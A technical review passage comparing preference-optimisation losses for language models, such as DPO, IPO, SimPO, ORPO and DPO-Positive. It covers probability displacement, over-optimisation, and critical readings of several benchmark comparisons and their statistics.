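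### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute displacement to the softmax, which converts logits, the raw scores for each token, into probabilities. When training lowers one token's log-probability, it reduces that token's logit and raises the logit of each other token in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase.

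If four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, a gradient step of size 1 that lowers the last token's log-probability changes their logits by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Token D's probability could fall by at most 0.01, but A's rises by 0.10, and nearly all of that comes from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Lowering A's probability instead of D's raises the probabilities of B, C and D. The effect is therefore worst when the model was unlikely to write the rejected answer, which is common when another model or a person wrote the pairs. It is weaker when the answers are sampled from the model itself.

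They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data or UltraFeedback. During DPO, chosen answers, rejected answers and rephrased versions of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. The earlier supervised stage had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers by less, from −130 to −90. Concentrating probability on the most likely tokens can make a model repeat phrases, although eight epochs is much longer than a typical DPO run.

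Razin and colleagues object that squeezing alone can't explain why the chosen answer becomes less likely. They prove that in the simple setting Ren and Sutherland analyse, where answers are single tokens and the hidden embedding stays fixed, the chosen token never becomes less likely, because the upward push on it cancels the squeeze. In the example, training on B over D would raise B's logit, lower D's by the same amount, and leave A's and C's unchanged.

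In longer answers, the two pushes apply to different text after the first word where the answers differ, so they no longer cancel exactly. Squeezing may then operate alongside the similarity effect. The two accounts give different but compatible advice about data. Razin and colleagues' analysis favours pairs with clearly different answers, while Ren and Sutherland's favours rejected answers that the model might have written.

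*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the squeezing effect in vision-language models too, and links it to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but the gradient from the rejected answer can still be disproportionately large and noisy.

### Supervised training on both answers

Ren and Sutherland propose training on both the chosen and rejected answers during the supervised stage, then running DPO as usual. This makes the rejected answers more likely before DPO pushes them down, which should weaken the squeeze. They compared this method with the standard procedure, using ChatGPT and Claude 3 as judges. The table shows how often each judge preferred the modified version.

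| DPO epochs | ChatGPT | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The modified model starts out slightly worse than the standard one, as expected after training on rejected answers, but overtakes it during DPO. The judges' estimates of the gain differ, especially after two epochs, the setting closest to normal practice. Ren and Sutherland tested the remedy only with DPO. The remedy would also be a poor choice when rejected answers are dangerous or false, because the supervised stage would teach the model to produce them.

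### DPO-Positive

Other remedies change the loss so that it holds up the chosen answer directly. Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024. With r_w and r_l for the two log-ratios, its loss is

L_DPOP = −log σ( β · ( r_w − r_l − λ · max(0, −r_w) ) )

The penalty applies only when the chosen answer is less likely under the trained model than under the reference, so the original worked pair, with log-ratios of +2 and −1, has the same loss as in DPO. For the displaced pair, with log-ratios of −5 and −10, a λ of 5 changes the bracket from 5 to −20, and the loss rises from 0.474 to 2.127. The penalty therefore strongly pushes the chosen answer's probability back up towards its reference level.

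The penalty makes displacement harder, but it doesn't set a lower limit on the chosen answer's probability. While the penalty is active, a fall of 1 nat in the chosen answer's log-ratio cancels the benefit of a fall of 1 + λ nats in the rejected answer's. If the rejected answer's log-ratio fell to −40 while the chosen answer's stayed at −5, the loss would be only 0.313.

DPO-Positive adds its penalty to DPO's logistic loss and needs a reference policy. Razin and colleagues show theoretically that giving the chosen answer extra weight raises its probability, but they didn't include DPO-Positive in their refusal experiment. The next section describes a comparison of 20 variants that tests it.

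### Adding a likelihood term

The most widely used remedy adds −λ · log π(y_w) to the preference loss, where y_w is the chosen answer. Researchers have combined this term with the hinge loss in SLiC-HF, with DPO's logistic loss, and with the reference-free losses CPO, ORPO and SimPO. The term raises the chosen answer's log-probability with a constant weight λ, while DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' implicit rewards grows.

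This makes the size of λ important. At the start of DPO training with β = 0.1, the loss pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up with a strength of 0.05. Adding a term with λ = 1 raises that to 1.05 and leaves the downward push on the rejected answer at 0.05, so the update is mostly ordinary supervised learning. In the earlier example with gradients of lengths 1 and 2, any λ above 0.01 would have stopped the chosen answer's log-probability from falling.

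The term's effect depends on the task. It prevented the loss of refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment with DPO. In the earlier tests with SimPO, it improved results in mathematics but worsened them in chat, and it also worsened two-stage ORPO's chat results. A developer who cares about correctness or refusals has more reason to include the term than one who wants a higher chat score, and a small λ may reduce the harm to chat performance.

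### Newer remedies and a possible cost

Several other methods adjust the balance between the two answers. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* proposes multiplying the chosen answer's log-probability by ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖ while leaving the rejected answer's weight at 1. To first order, this guarantees that an update on a single pair never lowers the chosen answer's probability or raises the rejected one's. In the example, the weight would be 2, and the chosen answer's change would become 2 − 1.2 = +0.8. A method in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) instead weakens the downward push on the rejected answer. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) examines which replacements for the KL penalty in the RLHF objective would keep both probabilities from collapsing.

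Weakening the push on rejected answers could also make DPO generalise less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's updates into a part that raises the probability of chosen answers and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. On prompts like those in training, the raising part contributed most to moving the model towards its final answers. On unfamiliar prompts, the lowering part also influenced the answers later in training. This suggests, but does not prove, that lowering the probability of rejected answers helps DPO generalise better than supervised training.

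### Quality rises and then falls

Displacement concerns particular answers, but too much preference training can also lower a model's overall quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this in RLHF. The paper used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimised against the second model. Raising the second model's score too far can lower the gold score, because the second model copies the gold model imperfectly.

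DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss on DPO's gap, with seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own on 256 prompts.

With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference grew. Most runs with a small β reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single epoch. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150. The researchers evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

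They fitted the win rates with the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),  where d = √KL

This curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). It fitted the data with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as this curve, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

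At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference model than the 6.9-billion-parameter model did, and it began to deteriorate almost immediately. The larger model was more resistant to deterioration, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

IPO was generally less prone to over-optimisation and reached lower KL divergences at the same β, as Azar and colleagues' theory predicts. But because of this lower divergence, the IPO runs covered less of the KL range where performance declined under the other losses. Tang and colleagues found that the same β constrains some losses more than others, so some of IPO's advantage may disappear when training stops at the best point for each loss.

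### Length penalties and warning signs

Models can evidently over-optimise features other than length. When Rafailov and colleagues repeated the 2.8-billion-parameter DPO experiment with the length penalty from R-DPO, the relation between KL divergence and win rate changed, but quality still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse. Length was most closely tied to the implied reward in smaller models and in runs that stayed near the reference model, which suggests that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference, relies on simple features first.

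Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward predicted the win rate, so these standard training statistics could not be used to detect the decline. Chen and colleagues likewise found that ranking accuracy can keep improving while answers get worse. Shi and colleagues propose monitoring the model's token probabilities instead. They found that performance was about to suffer when the combined probability of the most likely tokens began to fall, or when the entropy among those tokens fell. A developer can compute both without a judge model, but sampling answers from several early checkpoints and judging them is a more direct test.

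### Too few comparisons to fix the policy

Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to the small number of comparisons relative to the number of possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three answers, and the data contain one label preferring the first to the second and one preferring the second to the first. With a uniform reference, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% minimise the loss, but so do 1%, 1% and 98%, even though the data contain no comparison involving the third answer.

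They also trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem with a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and the hinge loss all moved probability to sequences outside the data, and sometimes greatly reduced the probability of the sequences in the pair. The size of these shifts varied widely between repeated DPO runs. The toy problem exaggerates the shortage of data, so it is a weak guide to how often this happens in practice, but it shows that choosing one of these three losses doesn't prevent it.

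χPO attacks the problem with a stronger penalty for leaving the reference. As *SquareχPO* (2025) explains, it adds a χ² term to the KL penalty. The log-ratio in the loss then becomes log z + z, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y). On the original worked pair, this raises the gap from 3 to about 10, so the policy needs to move much less to reach the same loss. On the displaced pair, where both values of z are tiny, the gap stays at about 5. The χ² term therefore limits how far an answer can rise but does almost nothing to stop the chosen answer from falling. In theory, χPO needs data that cover only the kinds of answer a good policy would give, whereas DPO's guarantee requires coverage of every policy it might learn.

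### Evidence from newer models

Over-optimisation also occurs in models other than Pythia. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Gemma 2 2B on the Helpful and Harmless data, using DPO and the hinge loss. In Liu, Liu and Cohan's experiments, the win rates of Mistral 7B and Tülu 2 7B also peaked and then dropped as β decreased.

Later work has concentrated on getting more quality for a given amount of divergence from the reference model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts the KL penalty for each preference pair. In the developers' own tests, across four values of β on the Helpful and Harmless data, ε-DPO's best result was better than DPO's, and it needed less KL divergence than TR-DPO for similar quality.

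The curves that compare several losses under one setup come mainly from models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test larger ones. In their tests, larger models resisted over-optimisation better, so the first quarter of an epoch may be too early to stop training a modern model. The best number of updates also depends on β and the learning rate, so a comparison that gives every loss the same training schedule may train some of them well past their peak.

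## Comparisons of many losses under one setup

Most of the results so far come from researchers who compared their own new loss with DPO and a few others. Several groups have instead compared many losses using the same code, data and tests. They still disagree about which loss is best, largely because they held different things fixed.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

All runs should start from the same checkpoint, but the type of checkpoint can favour one loss. For example, starting from an instruction-tuned model puts the original ORPO at a disadvantage, because its supervised term is meant for base models.

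The comparison should also use the same preference pairs for every loss, and its results depend on what those pairs contain. A test on clean data can't measure the benefit of a correction for flipped labels, and a loss that prevents displacement has little to prevent if the two answers in each pair are very different.

Giving every loss the same β is unfair, because β means something different in each formula and the best values can differ by a factor of thousands. Giving each loss the same number of tuning trials is fairer, as long as the range searched suits each loss. A loss that gets more trials will tend to have a higher best score by chance. If equally good runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 5 will on average be 1.7 points above their mean, and the best of 27 will be about 3 points above it. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing settings on separate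 validation data and then reporting results from new runs with those settings.

Repeating a training run with a different random seed shows how much of a lead could be chance. The seed controls choices such as the order of the training examples. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO twice, changing only the seed, and got 16.5% and 12.4% on GSM8K. A 2-point lead between single runs of that model would therefore not show that one loss is better than another.

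Finally, the test has to measure what the developer cares about. Chat judges reward style as well as substance. Even exact-match accuracy in mathematics depends on how a program extracts the final answer from the text, and in Li's study, changing the extraction rule changed which loss scored highest.

### Twenty losses with five seeds each

In a single-author preprint from March 2026, Li compares DPO with 19 variants. The models are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Li built preference pairs from a model's own answers to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems and measured accuracy on its 1,319 test problems. All the losses share the same code, optimiser and schedule. Li did not tune them separately and says each used its published default settings.

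Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of the 20 losses, using five seeds per loss. Li then compared every variant with DPO using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts. Running 19 tests makes it more likely that at least one will produce a low p-value by chance, so Li divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 19, which gives 0.0026. The table shows 13 of the losses.

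| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | 1.6 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.4% | 1.6 | +1.7 | 0.219 |
| Robust DPO | 50.9% | 2.1 | +1.1 | 0.444 |
| Conservative DPO | 50.7% | 1.9 | +1.0 | 0.492 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.621 |
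| Hinge | 49.9% | 2.4 | +0.1 | 0.945 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| APO | 48.1% | 2.7 | −1.7 | 0.318 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | < 0.0001 |

Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO, and it performs worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO. Li compares this result with a 2018 study by Lucic and colleagues, which found that most variants of generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, did no better than the original under controlled conditions.

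### What five seeds can detect

The tests were too weak to support that conclusion. According to the paper's appendix, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 percentage point, or 0.8 standard deviations. But with five runs per loss and a significance threshold of 0.0026, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations is only about 2%. For an 80% chance, the difference would have to be about 3.4 standard deviations, or nearly 8 points if both losses vary as much as DPO did. Even at the usual threshold of 0.05, it would have to be about 2 standard deviations.

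ORPO's 4.1-point lead is therefore unresolved. Its 95% confidence interval, uncorrected for the number of tests, runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Li would have needed roughly ten seeds per loss to resolve a difference of that size.

The order at the top of the table makes some sense, because ORPO and DPO-Positive both keep the chosen answer's probability from falling. That should help in mathematics, where there are few other correct answers to which the lost probability could move. However, CPO also has a supervised term that should do this, and it beats DPO by only 1.7 points. Some of Li's labels are also loose. The paper describes DPO-Positive as a form of preference weighting and ODPO as online DPO, although ODPO usually means DPO with an offset. Some of the losses tested may therefore differ from the published ones.

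IPO also led in a separate comparison at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds, averaging 52.2% to DPO's 49.1%, and its worst run beat DPO's best. Three seeds are few, but IPO led by about 3 points in both sets of runs, so the choice of loss may matter.

Li nevertheless puts the effect of the loss function at about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size. The 1-point figure seems to come from earlier runs in which DPO, IPO and KTO were within 1.2 points of each other. Li later found a bug in those runs, and in the corrected ones the three losses differ by up to 3.2 points. In the 20-loss study, the averages differ by up to 8 points even without SimPO and AlphaPO.

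### A seed that changed nothing

The bug affected the order of the training data. PyTorch's distributed sampler uses a seed of 0 unless the programmer passes another, and Li's code never passed one. Runs with supposedly different seeds therefore processed the same examples in the same order and usually ended up identical. For example, DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 51.18% with all three seeds. After fixing the bug, Li repeated the main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters and part of it at 3 billion. Supervised training still came first and SimPO last, but SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%.

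The 20-loss study may also have this problem. Li reports that for 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was exactly the same with all five seeds, and attributes this to the sampler. But the accuracies of all 20 vary between seeds, with standard deviations of at least 0.6 points. Identical training runs would produce identical models, and their accuracies should match because Li's tests always take the most likely next token. The paper doesn't explain this conflict, so it is unclear what caused the variation on which every p-value in the table depends.

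Li also lists Cal-DPO among three losses whose training went wrong, because its final loss was between 10 and 45. But Cal-DPO's squared terms make its loss large even before training. At β = 0.1, the published formula gives a starting loss of 50.7, so a final loss between 10 and 45 would be an improvement.

### SimPO at the wrong scale

SimPO's poor result probably comes more from its settings than from the method. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so a pair's weight falls to 0.5 only when the chosen answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by γ/β = 5 nats. The chosen answer's typical token would then be about 148 times as likely as the rejected answer's. Meng and colleagues used γ/β of at most 0.80, with β from 2 to 10.

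With Li's settings, SimPO also gives almost the same weight to every pair, whether or not the model has already learned it. A pair in which the chosen answer trails by 1 nat per token has a weight of 0.65, and one in which it leads by 1 nat per token has a weight of 0.60. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weights would be 0.95 and 0.27. Li's version is therefore close to the unweighted training that Rafailov and colleagues used as a baseline, which produced degenerate text. The result shows that SimPO fails on this task with a very small β, but not how it compares with DPO when both are tuned.

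### The reversal at 7 billion parameters

SimPO did best at 7 billion parameters with the same β and γ. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K under two scoring rules. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible scoring uses a number found anywhere in the response. The 1.5-billion-parameter figures come from runs before the seed fix, because Li reports both scores only for those runs.

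| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Li's headline result uses strict scoring, under which SimPO rises from last place to first. With flexible scoring, SimPO comes fourth of five at 7 billion parameters, 4 points behind DPO. Flexible rules usually take the last number in a response, so a flexible score can be lower than a strict one if the model writes more numbers after its marked answer. SimPO's rise is therefore partly due to formatting, as Li acknowledges. Supervised training falls from first place to last under both rules.

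Li also didn't rerun the 7-billion-parameter models after correcting the seeds, so their ranking has no valid repeats. With 1,319 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO under strict scoring could be due to chance.

Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for the largest one. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and found little difference. But that model is a poor test because its scores depended mostly on formatting. Before training, it scored 10.7% with strict scoring and 62.9% with flexible scoring. DPO raised the strict score to 16.5% but lowered the flexible score to 42.9%. Supervised training also raised the strict score, but both it and SimPO cut the flexible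 score by about 20 points. All three methods therefore made the model worse at producing correct answers.

### Small differences outside the training task

Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH. Scores for five methods ranged only from 26.5% for DPO to 27.0% for supervised training, compared with a 19.3-point range for the same methods on GSM8K. SimPO scored 26.7%. With 5,000 problems, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. On three general benchmarks of science questions and common sense, every trained model's average was within 0.3 points of the untrained model's.

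Li takes this as evidence that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the training task. But short training on school mathematics hardly changed the abilities that the general benchmarks measure, so the methods couldn't differ much on them. The losses may differ more when a developer trains on broad chat data, which changes many more abilities.

### Equal searches for 17 algorithms

The main weakness of Li's comparison is that its settings were untuned. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), a Google Research study, tuned the settings of 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, giving each algorithm the same computing budget. For each one, they tried three learning rates, three strengths of the KL penalty and three values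 of a setting specific to that algorithm, after consulting its original developers.

The table shows how often each model's answers beat the supervised model's, according to a 7-billion-parameter judge. The last three methods use reinforcement learning. REINFORCE is a simple, old algorithm that raises the probability of answers with a high reward. The baseline is an expected reward, which is subtracted from the actual reward to reduce noise. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

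| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |

DPO is the only preference loss among the leaders on both tasks. IPO's win rate on dialogue is indistinguishable from chance, although Spangher and colleagues also name it as a consistent top performer.

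The results in the table are weaker evidence about offline losses than they appear, because the researchers used an online version of DPO that collects new preferences during training. Its β also can't be the usual DPO β, because the best value on both versions of the summary task was 0. With β = 0, the ordinary DPO loss is constant, so the model would learn nothing.

The win rates are also noisy. Each comes from 200 prompts and has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the study had a good chance of detecting a difference between two methods only if it was at least about 13 points. The researchers put the judge's accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, a model that was better on every prompt would win only about 70% of comparisons, and a true gap of 25 points would look like a gap of 10. GRPO's 75% win rate suggests that the mistakes aren't entirely random, in which case the judge's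 biases may have favored some methods. Some models also scored well on the training reward while repeating the same output. One response to a request for a summary was just the fragment "increa" repeated.

### Which improvements add up

A ranking of complete methods doesn't show which of their parts work, so *RainbowPO* started with DPO and added one part at a time, using Llama 3 8B Instruct. It built the preference pairs from the model's own answers, as Meng and colleagues had done. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with standard errors of about 0.8 points.

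| Added part | To DPO | To length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| Mixed reference | 40.2 | 47.5 |
| Contextual scaling | 41.1 | 45.9 |
| Constant margin | 41.7 | 42.8 |
| Rejection sampling of pairs | 42.9 | 43.2 |
| IPO's squared loss | 39.5 | – |
| Supervised term | – | 39.9 |

Contextual scaling, from an earlier method called MallowsPO, multiplies each pair's score gap by a factor that is larger when the reference model is more certain of the next token, in effect giving each pair its own β. Rejection sampling selects training answers that resemble what an optimal policy would generate.

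The mixed reference is a compromise between DPO and SimPO. It subtracts α times the reference model's gap plus (1 − α) times a constant margin. The best α was 0.25. With this value, the mixed reference slightly lowered the score of plain DPO but raised the score of the length-normalised version by 3.2 points.

The researchers have no explanation for such interactions, but length can explain this one. In the worked pair, the reference's gap of −60 is mostly due to the chosen answer's extra tokens, and DPO subtracts all of it. With α = 0.25, the loss subtracts only a quarter of it, leaving a gap of −57 + 15 = −42 instead of 3. After length normalisation, the reference gives both answers −1.2 per token, so its gap is zero and subtracting only part of it does no harm. A change that seems useless by itself may therefore help once length normalisation is added.

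The final method combines length normalisation, the mixed reference, contextual scaling and a change to the learning-rate warm-up. Its win rate is 51.7 with GPT-4 as judge. Removing length normalisation lowers this by 6.0 points, removing contextual scaling by 3.1 and removing the mixed reference by 1.1. With Llama 3 70B as judge, removing the mixed reference raises the score by 0.7 points, so its value in the full method is doubtful.

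Some of the other gains are uncertain too. The researchers list a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ for plain DPO and 10⁻⁶ for the length-normalised version, so the 2.4-point gain from normalisation may partly come from the higher learning rate. Changing the warm-up, which does not alter the loss, added 1.1 points. The researchers also chose settings and reported results on the same benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, using a single model. This favours whichever method they tuned in the most steps.

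Training length changed the comparison even more:

| Loss | One epoch | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38.0 | 43.7 |
| SimPO | 48.0 | 48.4 |
| RainbowPO | 48.1 | 51.7 |
| KTO | 35.6 | – |
| IPO | 34.8 | – |
| CPO | 31.9 | – |
| ORPO | 22.9 | – |

SimPO leads DPO by 10 points after one epoch but by less than 5 after three. RainbowPO matches SimPO after one epoch and outperforms it only with longer training. ORPO left the model's score unchanged at 22.9.

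### Preference training with and without SFT

The stages before preference training can matter as much as the loss. In *Insights into Alignment* (2024), Saeidi, Verma and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO, IPO, CPO and KTO, with and without an SFT stage first, and tested reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness. DPO scored higher without SFT than with it on nearly every benchmark. In mathematics, it scored 36.0 without SFT and 30.6 with it.

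Ethayarajh and colleagues had found the opposite, that DPO always did best after SFT. They measured how well models answered open-ended requests, which is what SFT teaches. SFT may add little to scores on multiple-choice benchmarks, or may lower them if its data are worse than what the model learned in pretraining. As Li points out, Saeidi and colleagues didn't repeat runs with different seeds or correct for the number of comparisons, so small differences between the four losses they compared are weak evidence.

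### Performance on unfamiliar topics

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether losses keep their advantage when the topic changes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B with DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. One test moved from Reddit summaries to news summaries, another from engineering questions to cooking questions, and a third from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence.

The table shows results for Llama when both training stages used only Reddit data. The win rates are against human-written summaries, with GPT-5 nano as judge. Semantic diversity measures how much the meaning varies across 16 answers to the same news prompt, where 0 means no variation.

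| Method | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 0.46 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 0.24 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 0.41 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 0.32 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | 0.21 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 0.35 |

The 58.1 in the DPO row comes from the paper's text and a smaller table, but the paper's main table gives 38.3 for DPO after SFT on Reddit and lists 58.1 for DPO without SFT. DPO would be ahead of KTO on news with 58.1 and behind it with 38.3, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two transfers better.

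DPO's win rate drops by 32 points from Reddit to news, while GRPO's drops by only 4. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline losses make models specialise too much in their training topic. But GRPO's drop is smaller mainly because it did much worse on Reddit, and the two methods score almost equally on news if the higher DPO figure is right. For a developer who cares about the new topic, scores on that topic are more useful than the size of the drop.

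The study used one configuration for each method and reported no repeated seeds. DPO and KTO both had β = 0.1, but DPO's learning rate was 10⁻⁵ and KTO's was 8 × 10⁻⁷, about 12 times lower. One would expect KTO's greater diversity and lower win rate on Reddit from a model that changed less during training, whatever its loss.

The choice of data had a larger effect than the choice of method. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B write summaries of the news articles, then trained on pairs with these as the chosen answers and the original human summaries as the rejected ones. This raised the win rates on news to 83.4 for SFT alone, 83.0 for KTO, 82.4 for ORPO, 80.2 for GRPO and 78.5 for DPO. Each method gained at least 20 points over Reddit training, while the gap between the best and worst methods was about 5 points. A tenth of the new data worked about as well for the four offline methods.

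The gain came with a loss of variety, which win rates do not measure. Semantic diversity fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for the offline methods, and the models began to use the teacher's template, with openings such as "The article discusses". About 10% of their summaries did this, compared with 0.2% of human ones. Diversity stayed higher with GRPO and PPO, at 0.25 and 0.22.

The choice of loss mattered in the safety test. OLMo models fine-tuned on the larger model's safe answers gave acceptable responses to 95.6% of prompts about violence, according to OpenAI's moderation tool. Further training with DPO on the same data lowered this to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. On Llama, DPO caused no such drop. The drop on OLMo resembles the decline in refusals that Razin and colleagues traced to displacement, although Karouzos and colleagues didn't measure the answers' probabilities.

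### Data, algorithm and reward model

Spangher and colleagues report that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO slightly outperformed DPO on several benchmarks, and that larger reward models and synthetic data labelled for helpfulness also improved results. The study covered few algorithms and a narrow range of settings.

Later experiments, including the work on news summaries, strengthen the case for data. When Meng and colleagues picked the pairs with a stronger ranking model, the length-controlled win rates of both DPO and SimPO rose by 8 to 9 points, more than SimPO's lead over DPO with either ranking model.

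Li's ranking of factors can't be used to compare data with algorithms, because all the preference data came from one source. Model size, the largest factor in the ranking, is also not a training choice in the same sense as the other factors. Before any preference training, the Qwen models scored 19.6% at 0.5 billion parameters and 75.8% at 7 billion, so most of the difference between sizes didn't come from that training.

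### Why the rankings disagree

The table adds the comparison of eight losses by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

| Study | What varied | Tuning and repeats | What it measured | Which loss led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 20 losses at 1.5B; fewer methods at 0.5B to 7B | No tuning for each loss; five seeds at 1.5B, no working repeats at 7B | Mathematics, general benchmarks | ORPO at 1.5B, not significantly; at 7B, SimPO with strict scoring and DPO with flexible |
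| Spangher and colleagues | 17 algorithms, with online DPO | Equal grid search for each | Win rate over SFT on summaries and dialogue | GRPO on summaries; DPO and REINFORCE with baseline on dialogue |
| *Insights into Alignment* | Four losses, with and without SFT | No repeated seeds | Reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness | DPO improved when it skipped SFT |
| *RainbowPO* | Seven parts of the loss and data, six existing methods | Stepwise tuning on the test benchmark | AlpacaEval 2 | RainbowPO, then SimPO |
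| Karouzos and colleagues | Five methods, two models, several data sources | Fixed settings, no repeats reported | Win rates on new topics, safety, diversity | Depended on the data and model |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Eight losses | β and learning rate tuned for each | Chat, summaries, mathematics | Pairwise losses, close together, on the 8B chat and 14B mathematics models |

SimPO has the most contradictory results. It scores far above DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after one epoch, but far below it on GSM8K in Li's 1.5-billion-parameter runs. The size of its target margin probably explains much of Li's result. The task matters too, since SimPO also lowered GSM8K accuracy when Meng and colleagues tuned it for chat. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for each task, it performed close to DPO on both chat and mathematics.

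ORPO's rank varies across these comparisons mainly because of its supervised term. In Li's mathematics test, where imitating worked solutions is useful, ORPO had the highest average among the preference losses, though plain supervised training did better. ORPO came last on AlpacaEval 2 in the *RainbowPO* comparison, where the model could already chat and the term mostly taught it to copy its own sampled answers. When Gorbatovski and colleagues removed the term, ORPO matched DPO.

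IPO's record against DPO is also mixed. In Li's tests, IPO scored about 3 points higher than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but about 2 points lower at 7 billion. In *RainbowPO*, it scored 2 to 3 points lower on AlpacaEval 2. The two studies tested IPO with very different amounts of restraint. Li used β = 0.1, which sets a target gap of 5 nats, while the best value in *RainbowPO* was 0.001, which in the same formula sets a target of 500. Li also used β = 0.1 for DPO, ten times the value that worked best for DPO in *RainbowPO*. Liu, Liu and Cohan had likewise found that β = 0.01 suited a Mistral chat model better than 0.1, so the apparent disagreement about losses is partly due to different choices of β.
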